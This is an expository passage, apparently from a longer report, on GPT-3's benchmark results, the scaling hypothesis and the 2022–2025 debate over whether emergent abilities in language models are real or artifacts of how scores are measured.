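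GPT-3's results on reading comprehension were mixed. It came within a few points of people on one set of conversational questions, but on the high-school questions in RACE, which is taken from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, it scored 46.8 per cent against 90.0 for the best fine-tuned system. On QuAC, a test built from dialogues about a text, scores rose smoothly with model size, but slowly. GPT-3 scored 44.3, only 3.4 points more than the 13-billion-parameter model and 30 points below the record. At that rate, matching the record would take about 33 more doublings in size, or a model several billion times as large.

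No model could reverse a word, such as turning "stcejbo" back into "objects". One likely obstacle is that the models process text as tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, so most words are not split into individual letters. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 could remove stray punctuation from between a word's letters about 67 per cent of the time, which also requires some knowledge of spelling.

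Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3's design partly explained its failures on ANLI, RACE and QuAC. GPT-3 processes text only from left to right, which may hurt its performance on tasks that require looking back and comparing two passages. If so, these failures showed a weakness of one kind of model, and more scale might not be the most efficient way to fix it.

### The scaling hypothesis

The independent writer Gwern Branwen drew the boldest conclusion from these results. The strong form of the hypothesis in Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020, since revised several times) is roughly that once developers have a network design that works at any size, they need only train larger versions on more varied data. Increasingly sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. Branwen contrasts this with a weaker form, which the essay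 attributes to DeepMind, in which researchers must still invent the right algorithm for each part of a mind before scaling it up.

In this argument, a model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then grammar, all of which reduce its loss substantially. What it learns later reduces loss only slightly. Suppose a model can't tell whether "Janelle" should be followed by "he" or "she". Guessing at random adds one bit (0.69 nats) of loss at each pronoun. Averaged over a sentence, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader would notice a wrong pronoun. Errors of logic, or about who is alive and who is dead, are rarer still and add even less to the average loss. Branwen estimates that people predict text at about 0.7 bits per character and concludes that a model would have to reason much as they do to close the last small gap between its loss and theirs.

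This is the enthusiasts' argument that nost would later dispute. Branwen concedes that it long seemed like a magic trick, since it doesn't guarantee that an affordable model would come close to perfect prediction. Branwen had suspected from earlier large models that the curves were starting to bend, and had expected further scaling to be hard to justify at around 100 billion parameters. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind about whether scaling was feasible.

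The paper's data support part of this. Loss kept falling, and examples in the prompt helped large models far more than small ones. On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, the examples added 4 points to the smallest model's score and 27 to GPT-3's. But the data do not support the claim that the required behaviour emerges on every task, as the ANLI and QuAC results show.

Some of the numbers in Branwen's essay also need correcting. Branwen wrote that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure appears to be in bits and the second in nats. GPT-2's loss in nats was about 2.3, so the reduction was closer to a quarter. Branwen also extended the power law to a loss of 1.24 for a model with a thousand times GPT-3's compute, although Kaplan and colleagues had expected the curve to flatten at or before a loss of about 1.7. A third forecast looks better. Branwen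 judged by eye that models would master WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, by 10 trillion parameters. Extrapolating from the gain in few-shot scores between the two largest GPT-3 models gives about 90 per cent at that size, close to the 94 per cent that people score.

Branwen was more cautious about which abilities would appear, and when. In the essay, Branwen asks whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, answers "Not that I know of," and gives much the same answer about what a still larger model would learn.

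### The case for gradual progress

Forecasters who expected AI to advance gradually saw GPT-3 as a continuation of existing trends. They could point to results on Penn Treebank, a collection of text long used to compare language models. GPT-2's uncertainty about each word was equivalent to choosing among about 36 equally likely words, and GPT-3's to choosing among about 20. Some argued in 2021 that this put GPT-3 perhaps a year or two ahead of the trend, which is noticeable but not a sharp break from the past.

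The GPT-3 paper supports the gradualists on averages and on tests of knowledge. Their opponents replied that nobody cares about Penn Treebank for its own sake, and that the trend line did not show at what loss a model would begin to learn from examples in its prompt. The gradualists reasonably answered that they had not predicted such learning would be absent, and that a theory isn't refuted by a question it didn't address.

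Even the smooth results were harder to forecast than they look. A straight line through the few-shot TriviaQA scores at 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives 86 per cent for GPT-3, which scored 71. A curve that flattened towards 100 would have come closer, but a forecaster would have had to guess how soon it would flatten. The GPT-3 results showed that many abilities had grown smoothly, but they were much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted those abilities.

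### What the sceptics expected

Many researchers reacted coolly at first. Within days, nostalgebraist (2020) wrote that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2", which was accurate as a description of the design. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen's follow-up of May 2022, recalls widespread scoffing at the waste of training a model more than 100 times larger for moderate gains in test scores. Branwen was not a neutral witness, but there were some grounds for the complaint, because fine-tuned models, often far smaller, still held the record on most of the reading tests.

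In November 2021 nost predicted, more specifically, that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not. They would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but would remain weak at it compared with their other abilities.

The second half of that claim about GPT-2 was already doubtful in 2020. Brown and colleagues had tested their models on analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which ask for the pair of words related in the same way as a given pair. When given examples, the 1.3-billion-parameter model, close to GPT-2 in size, got 40.6 per cent right and GPT-3 got 65.2 per cent. College applicants averaged 57 per cent. GPT-3 also improved at arithmetic, where vocabulary is little help. This matters because a sceptic could say that the analogy questions mostly test vocabulary.

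Later models showed that nost was wrong about what language models would become. By 2026 AI systems were proving new theorems, which is abstract reasoning by any ordinary standard. Developers had made these systems larger, but had also added a great deal of training after the next-token stage, so their success does not show how far next-token training alone would have taken them.

Bisk and colleagues' deeper objection was that a model trained only on text lacks the experience of the world that gives language its meaning. Brown and colleagues partly agreed. GPT-3 had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge, even though it set a record on a multiple-choice test of everyday physics. If understanding means answering such questions correctly, the objection is a forecast that more capable models could prove wrong. But no model's scores could count for or against it if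 understanding means something that answers can't demonstrate.

GPT-3's own developers raised the doubts that have held up best. Brown and colleagues wrote that scaling up pure next-token prediction would probably hit limits, partly because it weights every token equally. They proposed learning goals from human judgements, further training with reinforcement learning, and adding images, all of which labs later did.

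## The sudden abilities reported in 2022

GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose abruptly with model size, whereas its quiz scores had risen steadily. On three-digit addition, every GPT-3 model with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8 per cent right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 per cent.

In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues used this as the first of their three examples of sudden gains. In June, a group led by Google researchers called such abilities "emergent" and collected dozens more examples.

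### Anthropic's four claims

Ganguli and colleagues argued that a large model's general performance improves smoothly with scale, but specific abilities can appear abruptly. They also argued that such a model's inputs and outputs are open-ended, because people can ask it about anything and nobody can predict exactly how it will answer.

To illustrate smooth improvement, researchers asked language models to predict how people would rate films, a task the models had not been trained for. The typical error fell steadily with size, from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. The best specialised system had an error of 0.82. The researchers calculated that, if the trend continued, a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match it, so the trend was mainly a reason not to scale up a language model for this task.

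The claim about inputs is that a model can have abilities nobody has tested. The makers of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found ways to make it discuss any subject, which gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do. Outputs are hard to predict even when the question is fixed. When the researchers asked a 52-billion-parameter assistant to say something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and got several of the facts wrong.

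Even a lab that sees smooth improvement on every task it measures, and forecasts those scores well, could therefore be surprised by a model's ability at a task it never thought to measure.

### How sudden the three examples were

The other two examples of abrupt gains came from exam questions and programming. The exam questions, from the MMLU benchmark, have four options each, so guessing scores 25 per cent. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, and the full 280-billion-parameter Gopher scored 60 per cent. In a series of Google models that write short programs, the share of programs that solved the set problem rose from 6 to 13 per cent between 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, after hardly rising over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

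The gaps between the models make it hard to tell how sudden these gains were. DeepMind trained no Gopher model between 7.1 billion and 280 billion parameters, a 39-fold gap. A score that rose by about 6 points with every doubling would have given much the same results as one that jumped somewhere within that gap. The addition scores have the same weakness, because GPT-3's score goes from 8 to 80 across a 13-fold gap. The larger program-writing model is only twice the size of the smaller one, so that pair is better evidence of a sharp change. But the change was only 7 points, and the larger model's programs still failed 87 per cent of the time.

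Ganguli and colleagues did not count how often jumps occur. They believed, on what they called anecdotal evidence, that jumps affect "only a minority of tasks" but are "not especially rare". They asked for a systematic study of how common jumps are, which kinds of task they affect, what causes them and whether anything gives advance warning.

### A definition of emergence

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) surveyed published results from several families of models. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They took the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a large and complex enough system can behave in new ways that its parts do not explain.

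On a graph, an emergent ability is a score that stays near chance until the model reaches some critical scale, then rises well above chance. Wei and colleagues called this a phase transition, a physics term for changes such as freezing. But they were describing how scores changed with scale, and most of their evidence doesn't show whether the model changed abruptly inside.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gave eight examples of abilities that emerged in models prompted with at most a few worked examples. Four came from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by researchers around the world. In these, models had to do short sums, turn phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, unscramble words, or answer questions in Persian. In another test, models had to work out directions such as "north" in a grid described in text, and only the largest GPT-3 model did better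 than chance.

TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, shows how a test's design can affect the curve. Its creators chose questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong, so GPT-3 unsurprisingly stayed at chance at every size. Gopher's rise at 280 billion parameters is more informative, because nobody had selected the questions to be hard for Gopher. The last two of the eight are MMLU and a test of word meaning.

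Wei and colleagues also listed the scale at which each ability emerged. These are some of their entries:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
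| Maths word problems with chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

LaMDA is a family of Google models designed for conversation, and PaLM is a larger Google model from April 2022. The entries span a 28,000-fold range of compute, so there was no single scale at which models became capable.

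Each entry gives the smallest tested model that did clearly better than chance. The true threshold could lie anywhere between that model and the next smaller one tested. An ability that passes the threshold is not necessarily useful. The table lists three-digit addition at 13 billion parameters, but the GPT-3 model of that size still got more than nine sums in ten wrong.

### Techniques that help only large models

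The benefit of some techniques for using a model also depended on scale. Wei and colleagues counted a technique as emergent if it had no effect, or lowered performance, until the model was large enough.

The best-known case is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has the model write intermediate steps before its final answer. On maths word problems, this beat ordinary prompting only when LaMDA was trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but improved performance at 68 billion. Anthropic researchers tested whether a model could predict which questions it would answer correctly by asking it whether its own proposed answer was true. This worked better than the standard methods only in their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters.

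Such techniques are another reason that small experiments can be misleading. A developer who tried chain-of-thought prompting on an 8-billion-parameter model would have seen no benefit and might reasonably have dropped the idea. A lab that had finished testing a large model before anyone thought of the technique would have underestimated what the model could do, because the technique improves results without changing the model's parameters.

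### Word in Context

GPT-3 and Chinchilla both did no better than guessing on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 had scored slightly above chance, at about 55 per cent, on one set of practice questions, but not on the official test.

Brown and colleagues suspected that the cause was GPT-3's left-to-right design, as they did for ANLI, or its training objective, which was always to predict the next token. They suggested building a model of similar size that could read in both directions. Google's PaLM, however, also reads from left to right. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM used about as much compute as GPT-3, and the 540-billion-parameter version used eight times as much. Wei and colleagues reported that performance jumped significantly between the two, to above chance.

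PaLM's result shows that a left-to-right model can do the task, but it is still plausible that the design made the task harder than necessary. A different design might have succeeded with much less compute, but nobody ran that comparison at PaLM's scale.

There is some evidence that the training objective mattered for other tasks. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) describes a version of PaLM that was given a little more training, in which it filled in missing or corrupted text. On 21 BIG-bench tasks that had been hard for PaLM or that it had mastered only at full size, the average score rose from 64.3 to 67.7 per cent. The score on one task, navigate, which asks whether a series of directions leads back to the starting point, rose from 55.3 to 67.0. Wei and colleagues had listed navigate among the tasks on which no model, even the largest, beat chance.

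DeepMind's Gopher beat its smaller versions on 55 of MMLU's 57 subjects, but scores in abstract algebra and high-school mathematics did not rise with size. In *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's researchers similarly concluded that larger models were unlikely to "spontaneously understand" these topics. AI systems have since advanced far beyond high-school mathematics, though only partly because of their greater size.

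In both cases the researchers had a reasonable explanation for the flat curve, but the curve was poor evidence of a lasting limit. Wei and colleagues therefore called the tasks that models could not yet do prime candidates for future emergence. They also warned that some abilities might never emerge, and that others might emerge but level off before becoming useful.

### Counting the jumps

Examples that researchers picked for being striking can't show how common jumps are. BIG-bench allowed a more systematic count. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, 450 researchers compiled its 204 tasks. The organisers wanted tasks they believed were beyond the models of the day, so the benchmark was not a random sample of useful work and favoured tests where scores start very low.

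The BIG-bench team, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), proposed two measures of how a score changes with scale. "Linearity" is high when the score improves reliably from one model to the next, and "breakthroughness" is high when the improvement comes only beyond some critical size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, give the formula for the second:

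breakthroughness = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. The sign is positive if the model with the highest score is larger than the one with the lowest. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The steps are 5, 10 and 70, and dividing the total gain of 85 by the middle step of 10 gives 8.5. Four models that improved in equal steps would get 3.

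The measure can give high values to gradual or small improvements. A family of 13 models, like LaMDA, would get 12 by improving in equal steps, which is more than the four models above get for an obvious jump. A score that hardly moves and then rises by 2 points can also get a very high value, because the typical step is close to zero. The formula can help find curves worth a closer look, but it isn't enough to determine what share of abilities are sudden.

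Wei and colleagues sorted the tasks by hand instead. Two of them looked at the results for all 210 tasks then in BIG-bench and agreed on which ones showed emergence. Their lists give these totals:

| How scores changed with scale | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 | 28% |
| Stayed near chance, then rose well above it | 67 | 32% |
| No model beat chance | 45 | 21% |
| Something else, such as noisy scores or worse results in larger models | 40 | 19% |

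Jumps occurred in a minority of all the tasks, as Ganguli and colleagues had thought. But of the 125 tasks that improved either smoothly or suddenly, slightly more than half improved suddenly. The hand count doesn't support Quanta Magazine's account that most tasks improved smoothly and predictably.

The hand count has its own problems, since the researchers set no fixed limit for what counted as near chance. The BIG-bench team had listed a periodic table task as having high breakthroughness, but it is on the list of smooth tasks. TruthfulQA is one of the eight leading examples of emergence, but the BIG-bench version is listed among tasks where scores were unrelated to scale. One of the emergent tasks, on logical arguments, has only 32 questions, so one lucky guess raises the score by about 3 points.

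The arithmetic tasks suggest that difficulty may explain some of the pattern. Performance rose smoothly on simple arithmetic, jumped on a harder version called modified arithmetic, and stayed flat on multi-step arithmetic. All three tasks may follow a similar curve, with the tested models covering a different part of it for each task. Researchers see a gradual rise if small models can make some progress on a task, a jump if only the largest models can do it, and no improvement if it is too hard for all of them. On this reading, the share of emergent tasks depends heavily on how hard the tasks are for the available models.

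Wei and colleagues found no clear overall trend in which types of task showed sudden jumps in performance. The rates of emergence were highest for analogies, word meanings, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. They were surprised that arithmetic and mathematics had relatively low rates, since addition was one of the first known examples of emergence.

The often-quoted total of 137 emergent abilities also needs to be read with care. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* combined the 67 BIG-bench tasks with 51 from MMLU and a few others. Counting MMLU as one test would cut the total by 50.

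### PaLM's smooth average

Of the 67 emergent BIG-bench tasks, 42 rose above chance only with a PaLM model. Those 42 tasks are a fifth of the whole collection. PaLM came in three sizes, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so each PaLM curve has only three points, and each model is roughly eight times the size of the one before.

These jumps did not show up in PaLM's average score. Google's announcement, *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, reports that the average over 58 BIG-bench tasks rose log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of scale added about the same number of points. Scores on tasks that jumped at different model sizes and on tasks that improved gradually averaged out to a nearly straight line.

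*PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* compared PaLM's results with a forecast the same writer had made before PaLM existed, by fitting S-shaped curves to GPT-3's scores on several groups of tests. PaLM's average performance matched the trend. Its scores were also on trend for reading and common-sense tests, but above trend on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding suite, and below trend on question answering. PaLM made large gains on ANLI, where every GPT-3 model except the largest had scored at chance.

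The writer attached little importance to the match because the average weighted the tests arbitrarily. Training methods had also improved in the two years since GPT-3, so PaLM should arguably have beaten the old trend. Still, the result is a fair example of forecasting in 2022, when forecasters could predict an average fairly well but its parts much less reliably.

### Thresholds that move

Wei and colleagues warned against treating the published thresholds as facts about the abilities themselves, and their own data support the warning. Some readers treated them that way, as if answering exam questions required a model of a certain size.

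Above-chance performance on MMLU emerged at 280 billion parameters in Gopher and at 70 billion in Chinchilla, but the two models had the same compute budget. The number of parameters is therefore a poor measure of scale when the amount of training text varies. The comparison doesn't show that the compute needed for MMLU fell. In both families the next model down had about 7 billion parameters and scored near chance, so the compute threshold could lie anywhere between the roughly 10²² operations used to train those smaller models and the 3 × 10²³ with which GPT-3 succeeded.

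The threshold for Word in Context is just as vague. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* puts it above 10²⁴ operations. Of PaLM's two larger versions, the one that used 2.9 × 10²³ operations failed and the one that used 2.5 × 10²⁴ succeeded, so 10²⁴ is only a round number between the two.

PaLM gives better evidence that a threshold can really move. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, its 62-billion-parameter version beat chance while GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did not. The tasks included Persian questions, reading comprehension from an American graduate-school exam, and guessing a film from a string of emojis. PaLM had used slightly less compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA, so neither parameters nor compute can explain its success. Wei and colleagues suggested that it succeeded because it had better training data, with more code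 and more languages than LaMDA's, and a better way of splitting numbers into digits. Testing each difference separately would have cost too much.

Once researchers know an ability is possible, they can also look for ways to produce it in smaller models. Instruction tuning first seemed to need 68 billion parameters. Victor Sanh and colleagues soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different network design. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models. A threshold in a 2022 table is therefore closer to the scale at which someone first succeeded than to the minimum scale required.

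One response is to measure progress by loss, which reflects data and training methods as well as model size. Berti and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Du and colleagues, who trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU and some mathematics tests, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, after which they rose abruptly. Loss predicted the scores largely regardless of model size. But a later study found two models with matching loss but very different abilities, so a loss threshold can also fail to predict abilities when the data changes.

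Thresholds that vary between model families also complicate the evidence against jumps. Sun and Wang (2025), also summarised by Berti and colleagues, compared thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 benchmarks. The models came from many developers, who used different data and methods. If each family jumped at a different size, the pooled results would still form a gradual curve. The study is therefore good evidence that these tests have no universal threshold, but weaker evidence about what a single lab would see when it scales up its own training method.

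### What "unpredictable" means

Wei and colleagues wrote that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". They presented this as a consequence of the definition. That is nearly right for a forecaster who looks only at scores, because chance-level results don't show whether or when larger models will do better.

But this is a limit on one method of forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues, who later argued that most of the jumps come from how researchers score answers, treat sharpness and unpredictability as separate properties. By 2022 nobody had found a measurement that predicted when an emergent ability would appear, but the survey could not show that none existed.

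Unpredictability is also a matter of degree. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested forecasts based on compute against the results of 36 model sizes. Overall scores on BIG-bench and MMLU were moderately predictable. Scores on single tasks were less predictable, but forecasts still beat both chance and a simple guess based on each task's average. A safety team could use such forecasts, but it would be unwise to rely on one for a single dangerous skill.

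A harder problem for forecasters is thinking of the ability in the first place. Nobody could have plotted the benefits of chain-of-thought prompting against scale before someone invented it, and AI Dungeon players were using abilities that its developers had not set out to offer. Even a perfect method for extrapolating scores would not have predicted these abilities.

When researchers could already test for an ability, they could look for early signs of it in the probabilities that models gave to correct answers. Wei and colleagues did this for six emergent BIG-bench tasks. Among the smaller LaMDA models, these probabilities improved steadily with size while scores stayed near chance, but the researchers could not tell from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

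## How measurement can turn gradual improvement into a jump

Some of the jumps reported in 2022 may come from how researchers scored the answers. If partly right answers get no credit, a model's score can stay near zero while the model steadily improves, and then climb quickly once the model gets most of the parts right. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this probably accounts for the published cases.

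### Scoring the whole answer

Exact match counts an answer as right only if every part of it is right. If an answer has k parts and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, the whole answer is right with probability p^k. With ten parts, that is 0.1 per cent when p is 0.5, 3 per cent when p is 0.7, 35 per cent when p is 0.9 and 60 per cent when p is 0.95. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds only 3 points to the score, while raising it by the same amount again, to 0.9, adds 32.

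Schaeffer and colleagues connected this to scaling laws. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. So p is e^(−loss), and the probability of getting k tokens right is e^(−k × loss). The table applies this to an imaginary family of models whose loss on a ten-token answer halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Relative size | Loss per token | Tokens right | Wrong tokens per answer | Whole answers right |
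|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 20% | 8.0 | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.80 | 45% | 5.5 | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 67% | 3.3 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |

A researcher who counted wrong tokens would see progress at every step, but with exact match they would see almost none across the first three models.

Under the formula, longer answers delay the rise without changing its shape, at least on the logarithmic size axis these graphs normally use. Doubling the length of the answer has the same effect as doubling the loss, which moves every score in the last column down one row. The steepness of the rise depends on how fast the loss on that task falls.

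GPT-3's three largest models scored about 1, 8 and 80 per cent on three-digit addition. If the formula holds, the loss on each sum fell about 1.8-fold when model size rose 1.9-fold, and then 11-fold when size rose another 13-fold. Both steps fit roughly the same power law, with an exponent of about 0.9, so the jump from 8 to 80 per cent doesn't require any sudden change in the model. But 0.9 is very steep compared with the 0.35 that the corrected Chinchilla equation gives for the effect of model size on loss on general text. All-or-nothing scoring hid the early progress at addition, but the models also seem to have been improving at it unusually fast.

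### When the parts are not independent

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, but defend it on the grounds that the resulting curves look like the published ones. The assumption can matter a good deal. If a model gets 90 per cent of parts right on ten-part answers and its errors are independent, it gets 35 per cent of whole answers right. If it instead gets all the parts of an answer right or all of them wrong, it scores 90 per cent, and exact match distorts nothing. If it makes exactly one mistake in every answer, it scores zero.

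Questions also differ in difficulty. If p is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.81 on the other half, the average is still 0.9, but the exact-match score is 51 per cent instead of 35. Models master easy questions at smaller sizes than hard ones, so scores on real tests, which mix the two, should tend to rise more gradually with size than the formula implies.

### Too few models and too few questions

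The gap in size between GPT-3's two largest models could hide a steady improvement. Under the power law that fits the addition scores, models with 25, 50 and 100 billion parameters would have scored about 25, 49 and 69 per cent, but the published graph has no points between 8 and 80 per cent.

Researchers can get more closely spaced measurements by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022), Xia, Artetxe and colleagues tested checkpoints of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, at six sizes from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. On BIG-bench tasks where the finished models showed a jump, scores grew smoothly during training, though with large fluctuations between checkpoints. This is decent evidence that some jumps were partly due to gaps in the data. A half-trained large model isn't quite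 equivalent to a fully trained small one, but Xia and colleagues found that models with the same loss on general text performed similarly whatever their size.

Small tests cause a different problem. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions, just like a model that can't do the task at all. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a limit of resolution, since a test of n questions can't register a success rate below 1/n. Researchers can fix this for arithmetic by generating thousands of sums, but it's harder to extend a test whose questions people have to write by hand.

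However, resolution can't explain every flat line. On MMLU's 14,042 test questions, guessing gives 25 per cent, give or take about 0.4 points, so an improvement to 27 per cent would be easy to detect.

Developers also usually train only one model of each size, and chance affects how well it performs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of the same small models with different random seeds, the numbers that set the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. According to Berti and colleagues, the study used 200 to 250 copies at each size for counting and addition. Near the size where a jump would appear, the copies split into one group that mostly failed and another that mostly succeeded, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A developer with one copy per size might see either a jump or a smooth curve,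 depending on which group each copy fell into.

The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy, so the scoring method did not cause it. Their result undermines the idea that an ability appears at a fixed model size. It is less reassuring for a lab that trains a single large model, because that model will still fall into one group or the other.

### Probabilities that rise without any skill

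The researchers who had reported the jumps also found the first evidence for the scoring explanation. According to Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, the BIG-bench team found that log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the correct answer) improved smoothly on tasks where the usual score jumped.

Wei and colleagues saw the same on the six LaMDA tasks they checked, but what it meant depended on the kind of task.

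Three of the six tasks required models to write out an answer: modified arithmetic, unscrambling words, and converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Loss improved on these tasks, as the p^k argument would predict, but it also began to fall faster at about the model size where scores rose sharply. Wei later pointed out that the bend in the loss curve was large on the phonetic task and would have been hard to predict. Changing the metric made these curves smoother but did not remove every sign of a sudden gain.

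The other three tasks were multiple choice, where the improvement in loss meant less than it seemed to. Wei and colleagues found that larger models gave higher log-likelihood to both the right and the wrong options. Both averages can rise, even though the probabilities of the options must add up to one, because they are averages of logarithms.

Suppose every question has two options. A small model puts 99 per cent on one of them and is right half the time, so its average log-likelihood for the right option is (ln 0.99 + ln 0.01)/2, or −2.31. A larger model always puts 50 per cent on each option, which gives −0.69. The average log-likelihood is much higher for both the right and the wrong option, although neither model can tell which is right. The larger model is just no longer overconfident. Wei and colleagues gave the same explanation, that larger models produce less extreme probabilities.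 Accuracy rose sharply only when the log-likelihoods of the right and wrong options separated.

Xia and colleagues found much the same pattern on 74 multiple-choice tasks. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower perplexity means the model assigns the text a higher probability. Larger models had lower perplexity on both right and wrong options, and even on strings of random tokens. Accuracy depended on the gap in perplexity between right and wrong options. On six tasks that had shown jumps, accuracy rose steeply once the model's perplexity on general text fell below about 8 (a loss of 2.1 nats). The gap began to widen at the same point in the two largest models.

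Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) later accepted, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, that this complicates the link between loss and scores. They traced the difficulty to the specific wrong options in each question, because a model's score depends on how much probability it gives to those as well as to the right one. On multiple-choice tests, a smooth rise in the probability of right answers is therefore weak evidence that a skill is growing slowly. It is much better evidence in arithmetic, where a model must find the answer among a huge number of possible strings.

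### Changing the score

Schaeffer and colleagues drew three testable predictions from the scoring explanation. If exact match causes the jumps, scoring the same answers another way should remove them. A larger test should show that small models occasionally succeed, and accuracy should fall by a predictable amount as answers get longer.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. Scoring by exact match showed a jump on the longer answers as model size increased. Scoring the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct an answer, showed steady improvement instead. With more test problems, even the smallest model did better than chance by exact match. Accuracy fell roughly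 geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if a model has probability p of getting each token right and therefore probability p^k of getting all k tokens right.

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model answers 2724, only one token is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to grade arithmetic by edit distance, but it doesn't weaken the argument much. The argument only needs edit distance to show that the models' answers were changing gradually before many of them became fully correct, and a poor measure of mathematical skill can still show that.

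Their complaint about the graphs is stronger. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of the larger test with accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 10 to 100 per cent takes up the same space as one from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The curve looks smooth, but on the longer answers accuracy went from under 10 per cent to nearly 100 between the two largest models. The graph also covered only four models, because OpenAI offered no others to outside users at the time, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next. Four points with a gap that wide can't establish that the improvement was smooth. They do show that the small models were not completely incapable of the task, which was the more striking part of the original claim.

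The next test covered all of BIG-bench, where at most five of the 39 metrics produced any jumps by the "breakthroughness" formula. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent tasks, more than 92 per cent of cases used either exact match or the standard multiple-choice score, which gives a point when the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that if the abilities themselves were sudden, jumps should appear under every reasonable metric.

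The 92 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how often BIG-bench uses those two scores. If nine tasks in ten used them, about nine jumps in ten would involve them even if the choice of score had no effect on jumps. Berti and colleagues also think the formula's cut-off for a jump was too strict. Schaeffer and colleagues required a value above 100, while Berti and colleagues would have counted some cases above 20.

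Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of photographs with an error below a fixed cut-off, larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a group correctly.

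These experiments prove that the choice of score can turn smooth improvement into a jump, but they can't show how many of the published jumps arose that way. The evidence supports the paper's cautious conclusion that language models may still have emergent abilities, but that the earlier examples were likely a mirage. Elsewhere the paper calls metric choice "likely wholly responsible". Schaeffer said more bluntly in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

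### The flat start on exam questions

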